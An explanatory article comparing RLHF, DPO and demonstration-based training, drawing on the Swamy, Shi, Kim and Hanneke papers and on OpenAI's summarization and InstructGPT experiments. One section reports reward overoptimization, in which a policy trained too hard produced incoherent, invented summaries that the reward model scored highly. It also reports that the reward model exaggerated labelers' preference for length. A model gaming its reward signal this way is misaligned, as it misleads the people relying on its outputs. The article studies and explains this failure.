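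At first sight there should be no benefit. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, is that processing data can't increase the information it carries about its source. Let $P$ be the labelers' preferences, $D$ the comparisons they made, $\hat r$ the reward model trained on $D$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy trained on the reward model's scores. Then

$$I(P;\hat\pi) \;\le\; I(P;\hat r) \;\le\; I(P;D),$$

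where $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits that $B$ conveys about $A$. The policy writes new answers during reinforcement learning, but the reward model scores them, so they bring in no new human judgments. DPO skips a step at which information could be lost.

The inequality doesn't prove that DPO must do at least as well, because it doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. Extraction can be practically impossible, as with finding the prime factors of a very large number. Swamy and colleagues therefore also proved a theorem about the policies that the two methods produce.

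The proof starts by treating a policy as a reward model, whose score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the separate reward model can express exactly the same scores as policies can in this way. Training the reward model and training the policy directly then minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same scores. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximizes the average score plus entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is the answer's score. Since $r$ is also the logarithm of the probability that the directly trained policy gives the answer, the two policies are the same.

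For example, suppose the student's request has only two possible replies, and labelers prefer the polite one 80% of the time. The reward model fits this with a score difference of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Reinforcement learning turns that difference into odds of four to one, so the policy gives the polite reply 80% of the time. Direct training also reaches 80%, but in one step.

The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover. A second version adds a reference policy and shows that RLHF matches DPO, provided the best policies for the direct objectives lie within the set the developer searches. Both versions assume perfect optimization. The assumption that reward models and policies can express the same scores is more realistic, since developers often build both from the same network and change only the last layer.

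### The reward model helped anyway

To find out where the theory goes wrong, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on the Reddit posts and comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Every model began with SFT on about 117,000 human-written summaries. The researchers then trained some models with ordinary DPO, which they call offline DPO, on about 93,000 human comparisons. They trained the others with online DPO, in which a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 new summaries of each post and the policy trained on the best and worst. Both groups used the same loss function and settings, so a difference between DPO and PPO couldn't explain the result.

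GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training after SFT | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
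| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. For the smaller model, a second pass of offline DPO added 2.5 points, while a round of online DPO added 9.6 without any new human labels. With 600 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

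Online DPO might have taught the policy to write summaries that GPT-4o in particular rates highly. The 2025 version of the paper therefore also measured each policy's performance on the mathematical training objective, which doesn't involve GPT-4o, and a round of online DPO improved that too. However, the policy generated its 25 summaries in a single batch before training. Standard RLHF keeps sampling as the policy changes, so the experiment tested only a simplified form of RLHF.

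### Explanations that fell short

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations before proposing their own. One came from Tang and colleagues (2024), who concluded that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. The objection is that a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels these samples, so they contain no new information about what people want. This is the data-processing argument again, and it has the same weakness, because redundant data can still make learning easier.

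One form of that idea is that redundant samples reduce the computation needed to find a good policy, in which case adding more should help. The researchers tested this by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the data for online DPO, but the win rate rose by only about half a point at each model size. This counts against a general benefit from adding redundant samples, though it doesn't show that the original ones were useless.

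Another explanation concerns the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Song and colleagues (2024) proved that offline methods can't control this penalty properly unless the comparisons cover every answer the policy might produce. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but point out that adding an explicit penalty to DPO in earlier work didn't close the gap completely. They also note that both groups in their experiment used the same form of penalty. This second point is weaker, because online DPO trained on answers from its own starting policy and so had better coverage under the same penalty.

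Reward models might instead have an advantage because they can learn from a wider range of answers than policies can. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with a narrower set in which both summaries came from the SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winner. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and adding a round of online DPO raised that to 65.2%, so online training still helped. But online DPO started from the SFT model reached only 58.8%, two points above offline DPO, compared with six when using the human comparisons. The researchers expected these two results to be close, since the reward model was mostly relabeling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labeled. The smaller difference still suggests that the source of the answers explains part of the original gap, but the test can't show how much because it also changed who supplied the labels.

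The last rival explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. The experiments supported this, but reward models were also better at predicting labelers' choices on familiar answers. On held-out comparisons, the smaller reward model had a likelihood score of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for a policy trained to act as a scorer and 0.526 for one trained with DPO. Models that scored higher also picked better summaries in best-of-N sampling, once N was large enough. All three models started from the same network and trained on the same comparisons, so the reward model's better generalization is part of what needs explaining.

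### A judge can be simpler than a writer

The explanation that survived is a generation–verification gap in what the model has to learn from data. A reward model reads a finished answer and gives it a score. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists, so its score for a token must reflect all the answers that could follow. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the next token, this score is

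$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} \exp r(x,y).$$

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token continuations. The scoring rule $r$ may be simple, such as a preference for summaries that mention the main event, while $Q$ depends on which openings tend to lead to such summaries.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. A learner can recognize a successful route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze from any position, it needs to know the best direction at every junction. It might learn the checking rule from examples of good and bad routes long before those examples cover all the junctions.

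This isn't enough to explain the experiment, because the reward model and the policy had nearly the same architecture, so each could in principle express functions as complicated as the other's. The hypothesis also depends on neural networks learning simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks are large enough to represent complicated ones. A good deal of evidence supports this tendency, but researchers disagree about its cause.

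If training does find a simple reward model, reinforcement learning only has to choose among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. More precisely, a further theorem shows that for any subset of reward models, if the policy class contains the optimal policy for each, RLHF restricted to that subset returns whichever of those optimal policies best fits the comparisons. DPO searches all the policies, including many that aren't optimal for any simple reward model. In the 2026 abstract, Swamy and colleagues describe the smaller search as "requiring less data than offline" training. The theorem doesn't establish this, since it holds for any subset and doesn't show whether training finds a simple reward model.

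The researchers offer evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They tried reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters in best-of-N sampling. Larger reward models picked barely better summaries, whether the policy had 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, while the larger policy wrote clearly better ones. A small network therefore seems to be enough to judge summaries. However, noise in the human labels could also explain why larger reward models helped so little, by limiting what they can learn.

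### Tests that should close the gap

If the hypothesis is right, a reward model should stop helping when judging is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this condition in two ways.

They first shortened the summaries to two words, which leaves the policy little to plan. GPT-4o supplied the example summaries, the comparisons and the final judgments. The model trained with offline DPO beat GPT-4o's own summaries 21.9% of the time, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%. On full-length summaries, the same extra round had added 9.6 percentage points. The low starting point doesn't explain the smaller gain, because the odds of winning also rose much less (8% instead of 47%).

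The sampling procedure might explain it, though. The researchers drew the 25 summaries at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always chooses its most probable tokens. Since each summary was only two words long, many may have been identical. There would then have been few different summaries for reinforcement learning to select from, however simple the judge was.

The other test left the summaries at full length and made the reward harder to learn. It replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular reference summary. The reward model never saw the reference, so to predict the score perfectly it would have to have learned the reference summary for each post, and a policy that had learned the same thing could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and a further round of online DPO scored 0.352, so the reward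 model gave no benefit. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, which means there was still some room to improve.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the reward model in the ROUGE-L test was too inaccurate to improve the policy. A more informative experiment would make judging harder while keeping the reward model's accuracy the same.

The 2025 version of the paper also varied the amount of data. With unlimited comparisons, DPO should learn the best policy directly and the gap should vanish. Instead, online DPO stayed about 10–12 points ahead at every dataset size. That gap is roughly twice the one in the later version's main comparison, which is another reason not to rely on its exact size. Swamy and colleagues suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to start closing. They may be right, but if their hypothesis allows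 the gap either to shrink or to stay constant, neither result supports it much.

### A proof for answers two tokens long

The experiments don't settle whether learning a simple judge takes less data. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that it can, in an artificial task where every answer has two tokens. A total of $d$ numerical features describe the tokens, but only $k$ of the first token's features affect the reward directly. The proof assumes that the second token's contribution to the reward is known.

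A reward model has to find the $k$ features that matter. A policy choosing the first token also has to allow for how good the available second tokens will be, which depends on the reference model and can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in predicted reward differences is at most on the order of

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}$$

for the best reward-learning method. For DPO it is at least on the order of $d/n$. If 50 out of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 345 and $d$ is 1,000, so DPO needs roughly three times as much data, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model used 4.2–7.5% of its features, so 5% is not an absurd assumption.

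The method behind the best bound must search over possible sets of features, which is generally impractical when there are many. Shi and colleagues also give a bound for a computationally efficient method, but that bound shrinks only as $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that many comparisons the efficient method's bound is no longer below $d/n$. The proof therefore shows that learning a judge first can save data in principle, but not that a practical method achieves the saving.

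Their experiment gives some practical support. They trained GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of answers for quality or safety. As the number of comparisons fell, separate reward models did better than the scores implied by DPO.

### When the judge is the weak part

Learning a judge first can also make the result worse. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimization, so the only errors come from what the models can express. A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true reward. A policy class is inadequate if it doesn't contain the best policy.

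| | Adequate policy class | Inadequate policy class |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate reward model | Both reach the best policy | RLHF does at least as well |
| Misspecified reward model | DPO does at least as well | Either can do better |

An invented example shows how the advantage reverses. Suppose a model gives short, medium and long replies equally often, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model can only score a reply by multiplying its length by a constant. People prefer the medium reply to the other two equally strongly, so the best constant is zero and all three replies get the same score. With $\beta = 1$, reinforcement learning leaves the medium reply's probability at 33%. DPO avoids this restriction if the policy can give each reply any probability, and it raises the medium reply's probability to 58%.

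RLHF has the advantage in the opposite case, where the reward model is accurate but the policy can't produce the ideal mix of answers. RLHF optimizes the reward directly, while DPO finds the available policy that best predicts the comparisons, which may not be the one that earns the most reward.

Shi and colleagues reproduced both patterns by freezing parts of GPT-2 Large. When RLHF had the true reward and only half the policy's layers were trainable, RLHF did better than DPO. When the whole policy was trainable but only the last block and output layer of the reward model were, DPO did better. These experiments illustrate the theorems at a small scale, but a developer can't tell from them, or from the relative sizes of the two models, which case applies. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion, which would be a serious problem only if judging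 needs a large network.

The two papers also interpret the ROUGE-L result differently. Swamy and colleagues attribute it to the judging task being as complicated as the writing task. Shi and colleagues cite it as an example of how online training doesn't help when the policy class is inadequate. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a reward that depends on an unseen summary makes both the judge and the policy hard to learn.

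### What new comparisons add

The data-processing argument applies only while the set of human comparisons stays fixed. If labelers also judge the policy's new answers, they supply new information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for a simplified policy whose preferences are linear in known features.

Suppose the starting policy gives a polite reply 1% of the time. Only about 2% of its answer pairs then contain one polite and one impolite reply, so most comparisons provide no information about politeness. If the first round of training raises the rate of polite replies to 20%, the share of mixed pairs rises to 32%, which makes the next round's comparisons more useful.

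Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO needs on the order of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to reach error $\varepsilon$, where $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy's answers cover those of the ideal policy. In the worst case, a method limited to comparisons of the starting policy's answers needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. For an error of 0.1, the factors multiplying $C$ are about 2.3 and 100.

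This advantage requires labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but it doesn't require judging to be simpler than writing. It can't explain the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, because their online DPO used no new labels. But it is a reason for a developer who can collect more comparisons to collect them on the current policy's answers instead of on a larger set of old ones.

### Demonstrations can train a judge too

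Swamy and colleagues say that nothing in their formulation is specific to preferences and that a similar argument could apply to SFT. They support part of this claim with a theorem about SPIN, a method by Chen and colleagues (2024) that treats each demonstration as the winner against the policy's own answer. A linear version of SPIN makes the same updates as SFT on average, because the effects of penalizing the policy's samples cancel out. For example, if a policy gives two replies 90% and 10% of the time, a small update that raises the log-probability of the common reply by 0.001 lowers that of the rare one by 0.009, so the average change over the policy's samples is zero.

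The claim about simple judges could also apply to demonstrations. If learning which answers are good is easier than learning to write them, a developer with only demonstrations should use them to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning, as in inverse reinforcement learning. This is an argument against SFT, but not a reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations, because either can train the judge. Comparisons would be preferable only if the judge learned more from them per label or per hour.

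A theorem about demonstrations supports this reading. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, summarize the result, which Joshi and colleagues proved the same year. Every answer is either good or bad, according to an unknown rule from a finite set $\mathcal{R}$. The learner sees $m$ prompts, each with one good answer. Instead of imitating these answers, it keeps a weight for every candidate rule and combines the rules to choose its own. With high probability, its rate of bad answers is at most on the order of

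$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}.$$

With a million candidate judges, about 1,400 demonstrations bring this to 1%, ignoring constants. The bound depends on the number of candidate judges, not on how complicated a good policy is. Learning from demonstrations can therefore benefit from a simple judge even if no one compares outputs.

The theorem assumes that every demonstration is good, and it doesn't distinguish good answers from excellent ones. The learner can therefore at best match a standard that the labelers' writing already meets. This leaves out the case where comparisons are supposed to help most, when people can recognize better answers than they can write.

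Hanneke and colleagues' own theorem comes closer to that situation. A model, rather than a person, writes several answers to each prompt, and labelers mark which ones are good. Each answer has at least some minimum chance of being good, so with enough samples, at least one very likely is. The learner then picks out a good one by learning to compare pairs of answers and running a tournament.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that this is possible with a finite amount of data exactly when what they call the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which the candidate rules allow every combination of winners. For example, suppose each rule accepts either all answers below some length or all answers above it. Given one pair of a short and a long answer, either can win, but no rule favors the short answer in one pair and the long answer in another, so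 the dimension is 1.

They assume that labelers never misjudge an answer, just as Joshi and colleagues assume that labelers never write a bad one. To help a developer decide which kind of label to buy, a theorem would have to allow for both kinds of mistake and account for how long each kind of label takes to make.

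## The summarization experiments in which models beat their reference summaries

Two OpenAI summarization projects produced early evidence that training on comparisons can make a language model better than its demonstrations. Across the two projects, OpenAI also ran into two common problems, carelessly written demonstrations and misjudged comparisons. Both projects used posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". A dataset of such posts, also called TL;DR, treats each poster's own summary as the reference summary. In 2019 and again in 2020, OpenAI's labelers preferred the summaries of a model trained on comparisons over these reference summaries. The researchers distrusted the first result and designed the second project largely to fix what had gone wrong.

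### An early win that came from copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model. Labelers read a post and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these choices and used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They did no supervised fine-tuning on the reference summaries. As the policy trained, they kept collecting choices on its latest summaries.

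The approach worked well on a simpler task, continuing a passage from a book. One policy trained on 5,000 choices learned to write happy continuations, which labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. Another learned to write vivid ones, which they preferred 86% of the time.

The researchers tested summarization on Reddit posts and on CNN/DailyMail, the news collection mentioned earlier. To compare two sources of summaries, three labelers judged their summaries of 1,024 posts or articles, and the majority decided.

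| Contest | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy preferred to references | 96% | 84% |
| Trained policy preferred to SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| First three sentences preferred to references | 97% | 89% |
| First three sentences preferred to trained policy | 55% | 60% |

The policy beat human writers 96% of the time, but copying the first three sentences of the post did slightly better. The policy had also learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, though it was good at skipping greetings and other preamble.

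A sentence copied from the source usually remains true in the summary. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves and found that the trained policy was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. The SFT model, which paraphrased, was accurate on only 8 posts and 19 articles. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, so they had good reason to choose a copied sentence over a false one.

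That doesn't explain why the labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were applying a different standard from the one the researchers intended. Checking whether a summary copies the post is quick, and some labelers may have used it as a shortcut. The researchers didn't notice in time, partly because collecting labels during training left little opportunity for quality control.

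The first of the four premises failed, but the later ones held. The reward model learned what the labelers rewarded, and the policy learned to produce it. The 96% win rate couldn't reveal this failure because labelers from the same service, following the same instructions, supplied the training data and judged the results.

### A second attempt with closer supervision

For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues hired contractors they could work with directly. According to OpenAI's web post *learning to summarize with human feedback*, there were about 80, and they were paid by the hour, so they earned no more by rushing. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held one-on-one video calls with them. The researchers also collected comparisons in batches between rounds of model training, which gave them time to check the labels.

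The two projects measured agreement in different ways, because labelers chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020.

| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Between researchers | 61% | 73% |
| Between researchers and labelers | 38% | 77% |

On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years (48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020). Their agreement with the labelers rose from 17% to 54%. Some of the 2019 figures are uncertain because the paper's main text gives 46% as the raw agreement between researchers and labelers, while its appendix gives 38% and lists 46% as the rate between labelers. The improvement is large with either figure. In 2020 the researchers agreed with the labelers more than with each other, but the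 difference is only about one standard error, so it doesn't show that the labelers were more consistent judges than the researchers who had trained them.

Stiennon and colleagues filtered about three million Reddit posts down to 123,169, keeping topics that a general reader could follow. They kept only posts whose reference summary had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on the judgments. They set aside about 5% of the posts for evaluation and used the reference summaries of the rest for SFT.

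The labelers then made 64,832 comparisons. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) reuses this data and counts 76 labelers, 81 policies and 21,111 posts in it, or about three comparisons per post. The variety of policies matters because a reward model trained on summaries from only one model may misjudge those from another.

The researchers trained reward models and policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Each policy started as the SFT model and generated a million summaries during reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This took about 320 GPU-days for the larger policy, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for a day. A developer choosing between comparisons and demonstrations therefore has to consider computing time as well as labelers' time.

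### How the models did

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time. They preferred those of an SFT model about ten times as large only 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was 70%.

Labelers also rated individual summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger policy got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the SFT model of the same size. As one would expect of imitation, the SFT model earned perfect scores about as often as the people it imitated. Training on comparisons roughly doubled that rate, though labelers still found some of the policy's summaries inaccurate.

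The training also carried over to news articles, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a different style. The policies had seen news in pre-training but were fine-tuned only on Reddit. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy scored nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, while writing much shorter ones. Adjusted for length, its summaries also scored higher than the news references. This suggests the policy had learned something general about summarizing, although the news references turned out to be easy to beat.

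### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs of summaries that differed in one respect. In one test, labelers made small edits that improved a summary, and other labelers chose between the two versions without knowing which was which. They chose the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that, for example, a girlfriend did what her boyfriend had done. The larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time, so its scores depended on more than fluent wording.

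They also ran best-of-N sampling on the SFT model with two ways of picking the best summary: a reward model and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference. As the number of samples grew, picking by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than picking by reward model. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences on about 57% of pairs written by SFT models, but only about 50%, the level of chance, on the better summaries written by the policies trained on comparisons.

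This test comes closer than the main results to weighing demonstrations against comparisons, because ROUGE scores each summary by its overlap with the reference summary, which is a demonstration. But this is a crude way to use demonstrations, since a good summary can share few words with the reference, and the references themselves had faults. The test didn't include a reward model trained on demonstrations, which might have done much better than ROUGE.

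### Training too hard against the reward model

Labelers' preference for the policies' summaries rose with light training against the reward model, then leveled off and fell with further training. This is the limit on premise 4 described earlier. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the references. Training beyond that point pushed the policy toward summaries that scored higher than nearly anything people had written, and the reward model's training data included few examples that showed whether such summaries were good. The researchers measured this with an earlier reward model than the one used for the main results, so the turning point may have been different for the final policies.

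One post shows what happens past the peak. A 28-year-old man in San Jose wants to take up gymnastics and wonders whether he has left it too late. He is athletic and already does flips off bridges and on his snowboard. In his own summary, he writes "I want to do gymnastics, but I'm 28 yrs old" and asks whether it is too late to become a "gymnaste".

A policy trained against the reward model generated "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time", followed by a question about whether it was too late "given I live in San Jose CA". This summary is tidier than the poster's and includes more of his details, but it treats his city as a reason he might be too old, which makes no sense. A labeler could reasonably prefer either summary.

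A policy trained much harder wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It then cited logistical reasons, invented damage to his fitness and studies, and ended with an obscene demand to change some policy. Nobody would choose this summary over the other two. It makes many claims that sound specific to the post, and the reward model evidently scored such text highly because its training comparisons had included little like it.

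The researchers could find the peak only by asking people to judge the new summaries, so a developer who uses this method has to set aside labeler time to check the policy as well as to train the reward model.

### How much of the win was length

The policies learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit because labelers tended to prefer longer ones. The reward model exaggerated this preference. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, labelers chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

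To estimate what the policies' advantage would have been without the extra length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the labelers' choices:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = q_A - q_B + c\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}.$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are quality scores for the two sources being compared (such as a policy and the references), $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $c$ measures how much labelers favor longer summaries. Setting the two lengths equal in the fitted model removes the last term and leaves the difference in quality.

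With this adjustment, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the references fell from 70% to 65%. On the formula's scale, its lead shrank by about a quarter, from 0.85 to 0.62. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this policy and the SFT model of the same size. If the formula describes the effect of length correctly, most of the policy's advantage came from something other than length. But the formula assumes that doubling a summary's length helps every source equally, and a good writer probably uses extra words better than a bad one.

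Whether the length adjustment is fair depends on the question. Someone who wants the most useful summary within 48 tokens has no reason to mark a policy down for using more of them, since a longer summary can include another important point. But gains from length are weak evidence for the value of comparisons, because a developer who knows that readers like longer summaries can run SFT on the longest references.

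In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had a model write five improved versions of a summary of a post from the same dataset, then tried several ways of picking one. People preferred the longest version to a randomly picked one 65% of the time. The researchers' preferred method, which asked a language model whether each version made the change a person had requested, beat a random pick 56% of the time. Because choosing by length alone can produce a 65% win rate on this kind of data, the adjusted figure is more informative for the 2020 policy.

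### Whom the models beat

Reddit posters wrote the reference summaries themselves, adding a line after their story for readers who wouldn't read it. Nobody had given them a definition of a good summary or paid them to meet it, and some of their lines are jokes or pleas for advice rather than summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, however, judged every summary by how well it conveyed the post to someone who hadn't read it.

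To measure how much people could improve on the posters' own summaries, Scheurer and colleagues hired experienced annotators to write an ideal summary of each post in at most 48 tokens. In a blind test, evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries 72% of the time, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

This is slightly more than the 70% that OpenAI's best policy achieved against references of the same kind. If the Bradley–Terry model applied across the two projects, the policy would beat the careful annotators about 48% of the time using its unadjusted win rate, or about 42% using its length-adjusted one. The calculation is rough, because different people judged the summaries in each project and the 72% isn't adjusted for length, but it suggests that the policy wrote about as well as a careful person, or a little worse. OpenAI came to a similar view without these figures,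 writing that the models had "likely not reached human-level performance" because the references were not the best that people could write.

In Scheurer and colleagues' own experiments, the best system only tied with the annotators' carefully written summaries, with a win rate of 50.8%, despite using a much larger model and an additional kind of feedback. The system was based on GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and was first trained with SFT on summaries that a model had revised in response to people's written criticism. A reward model trained on comparisons then picked the best of 64 samples.

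The news references were even worse. In 2019, labelers had already preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. In 2020, the more closely supervised labelers gave the opening sentences an average score of 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54. Length explained some of the difference, since the opening sentences averaged 475 characters and the references 314. The researchers estimated that at equal length the opening sentences would still have scored 5.68.

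They then checked 143 of these judgments for labeler mistakes. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. These were the cases with the faulty references discussed earlier. Excluding them would have raised the references' score by about half a point relative to the opening sentences, closing most of the gap. The typical news reference was therefore nearly as good as the start of the article, but about one in seven was very bad.

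The 2020 result is good evidence that comparisons can train a model to write better summaries than the posters who wrote its demonstrations. It doesn't show that the model can surpass careful writers, since the labelers who preferred its summaries might have written better ones themselves.

### The baseline that OpenAI did not train

Reddit users had already written the demonstrations in this project, so these took no labeler time, while the comparisons took thousands of hours. The experiment therefore tested a model trained only on the demonstrations against one trained on the same demonstrations plus a great deal of paid work. It is unsurprising that the second model was better, and the size of its lead can't show that comparing was the best use of the labelers' time.

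In the fair baseline, labelers would have spent the same hours writing careful summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues left it out because of its cost. This example uses invented times of four minutes for a comparison and eight for a careful summary. The 64,832 comparisons would then take about 4,300 hours, in which labelers could write about 32,000 careful summaries. That is a little over a quarter of the number of references that the SFT model trained on, but the summaries would be of much higher quality. A model could have trained on the free references first and then on the careful summaries.

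Most later work that reuses the dataset doesn't resolve this question. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) compares PPO with SFT on two open models, Pythia 2.8B and Llama-2-7B. With GPT-4 as judge, the PPO-trained versions beat the SFT models 70% and 68% of the time, and with a reward model as judge, 66% and 64%. Together with the Pythia experiments of Swamy and colleagues, these results show that adding comparisons to SFT also helps models other than OpenAI's. But humans didn't judge these summaries, and the SFT models had again learned from the posters' own TL;DRs.

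Scheurer and colleagues came closer to supplying the missing baseline, because their annotators both wrote a careful summary and compared two summaries for each of 5,000 posts. GPT-3 after SFT on the written summaries had a win rate of 28.9% against the annotators' summaries. Using a reward model trained on the 5,000 comparisons to pick the best of 64 samples did better than every model that used only fine-tuning, the best of which had a win rate of 31.3%. Choosing between two summaries very likely took the annotators less time than writing one, since they had to read the post either way.

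This favors comparisons, but the two systems differed in more than their labels. The 64 samples came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, while SFT started from the base model because OpenAI didn't let outsiders fine-tune the instruction-trained version. Without the reward model, that version won only 22.5% of the time, so picking among samples clearly helped, but it required generating 64 summaries for every one a user would see. The paper gives a single cost of $40,000 for all the data collection and evaluation, so readers can't work out how much each kind of label contributed per hour.

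## InstructGPT and the small model preferred to a much larger one

After the summarization projects, OpenAI used the same method to train InstructGPT for almost everything its customers asked of GPT-3, including stories, advertisements, translations and questions about code. The best-known finding is that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 base model with 175 billion. This doesn't show that comparisons work better than demonstrations, because the small model had learned from both and the large one from neither.

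### How OpenAI built it

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They screened candidates by checking how often each candidate's rankings matched their own and by grading the answers candidates wrote to a few sensitive prompts.

Customers didn't often give GPT-3 instructions, so labelers had to invent the first prompts. OpenAI used these to train an early model on demonstrations alone, and released that model for testing in early 2021. Most of the prompts for the later stages came from customers' requests to it.

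| Dataset | Training prompts | Share from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11% | A written answer |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | 80% | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 100% | Nothing |

The researchers trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of all three, and it was more than four times the size of the smallest policy.

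In early trials, reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard language tests. To limit the damage, the researchers added a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the text GPT-3 was originally trained on, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of predicting that text in the training objective. The name InstructGPT usually refers to the models trained with this term.

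SFT and RLHF took little computing power compared with pre-training. Pre-training the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second. SFT took 4.9 (0.13% as much) and RLHF took 60 (1.6%). OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), suggests that so little training has limited ability to teach new skills and instead "unlocks" skills that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. This partly supports premise 2 because it means the model could already produce good answers, though not necessarily better ones than the labelers could write.

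### What the headline compares

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was preferred to the base model of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. When answers had to rely on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as the base model (21% against 41%).

InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71 ± 4% when the base model was given a few-shot prompt, which is text placed before the request to get the model to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prompt, and they used the one with the highest reward-model score. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this prompt closed nearly half the gap between the two models.

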